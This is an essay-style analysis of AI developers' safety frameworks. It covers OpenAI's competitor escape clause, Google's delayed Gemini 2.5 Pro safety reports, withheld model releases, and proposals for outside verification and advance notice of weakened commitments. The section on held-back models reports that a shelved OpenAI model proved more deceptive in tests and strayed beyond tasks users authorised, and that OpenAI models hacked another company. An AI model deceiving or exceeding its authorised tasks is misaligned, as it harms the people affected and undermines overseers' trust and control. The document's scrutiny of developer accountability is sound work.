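OpenAI added its own escape clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

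Anthropic's earlier clause was similar, but OpenAI explained its clause in the announcement, where customers and journalists were more likely to see it. That made the promise less impressive but more honest. The clause still has a serious weakness, because a careless developer could give OpenAI a reason to lower its safeguards, which could give others a reason to lower theirs. The requirement to announce any change is the best protection against this, as long as OpenAI doesn't control all the facts outsiders would need to judge the change.

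Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. By the end of April 2025, all three leading developers had published some warning that competition could affect their safeguards. They seldom gave that warning as much prominence as their promises when reassuring the public.

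Google's best-known dispute was about safety reporting. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, without publishing a report on its safety tests. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one near the end of April. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

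The disagreement was largely about whether an experimental release counts as a release. Labeling a model experimental makes little difference to the danger for members of the public who can use it. A developer can have an honest reason to try out an unfinished product, but if the label also postpones its safety reports, the developer has a reason to use the label more often.

### Models the developers held back

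In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and gave up any revenue from it that autumn.

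This supports OpenAI's credibility better than anything it has written in a framework. The results came from internal tests, so outsiders probably wouldn't have learned of them for some time if OpenAI had released the model, and a company that cared only about appearances would have been tempted to release it.

OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons for canceling the release. Its models had hacked another company in July, and a second incident could have brought lawsuits and harsher regulation. Customers might also have disliked a model that exceeded its instructions. And OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. But a company that cancels a release because it fears the consequences is responding to the right incentive. The decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a model that was profitable and safe for customers but dangerous to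 everyone else.

Anthropic's pause in general releases that November, reported by Eadicicco, is another test. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). OpenAI was selling a new model at the time, so customers could easily switch.

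It is harder to say whether the pause was costly. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that the delay would prevent something worse, or that a model worth holding back must be very powerful. If investors reward a pause, careless companies have a reason to announce one too, which makes a pause weaker evidence of good character. The reward would still be good for safety, because companies would lose less money by pausing. The length of the pause will be more informative than its announcement.

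Anthropic also paused after it had dropped its commitment to do so. It announced no such pause while the commitment was in force, and the new policy lets it pause whenever it thinks it should. This fits Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without binding itself in advance. But outsiders couldn't have predicted the pause from the policy, and they can't use the policy to tell when the pause should end.

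### How to make a promoted framework checkable

A safety framework should be worded exactly enough that two people who disagree about AI can agree on whether the developer has kept its promise. It should define what counts as a release, name the person who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and distinguish duties from aims. Some of Anthropic's roadmap goals come close to this standard. For its goal on finding jailbreaks, Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, explained how it would compare its own system with outside bounty hunters, and said it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Any exception should appear wherever the company advertises the promise, not only in the full policy.

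**Outside verification.** Outsiders can't check a promise if the developer decides when they may look. Anthropic's conditions for mandatory review depend mostly on its own judgements, although the Trust can intervene. A fixed schedule would remove that discretion. Karnofsky gives a good reason for moving carefully, which is that Anthropic has struggled to find impartial reviewers. Many of its employees have friends in the small field of AI safety, and their donations could fund the nonprofits that might do the reviews. Government evaluators or a levy on all large developers could reduce these conflicts of interest. Reviewers also need access to the tests, just as INPO's inspectors have access to nuclear plants.

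Anthropic commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. The check could catch a missing report or a skipped approval, but it wouldn't show whether a report was right, because Anthropic's policy limits the check to procedure.

Under version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic must report missed roadmap goals and important departures from the safeguards it has described. If an employee's complaint proves correct and involves a serious safety risk, the company must tell its board but only "may" tell the public. Requiring public disclosure, with a short delay to fix any security problem, would make it much easier to check whether the company keeps its promise. Critics would also need to punish concealed failures more severely than admitted ones, because otherwise the most honest developer will look like the worst.

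Anthropic promises to publish a new version of the RSP on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning before a commitment is weakened. Karnofsky began pushing for the 2026 rewrite in February 2025, and Thomas recalled that staff could see early discussion of it that January. In May 2025 the company published version 2.2, which still began with the old commitment. Anthropic hadn't yet decided to drop that commitment, but customers and recruits didn't know, as employees did, that it was in doubt.

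A developer could instead publish any proposal to weaken its framework, with its reasons, 90 days before the change takes effect. It could still strengthen safeguards immediately. Notice would give employees time to object, customers time to look elsewhere and legislators time to ask questions before the company benefited from the change. The delay would sometimes be inconvenient, particularly if a competitor released a dangerous model and the developer wanted to respond within days, but people have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.
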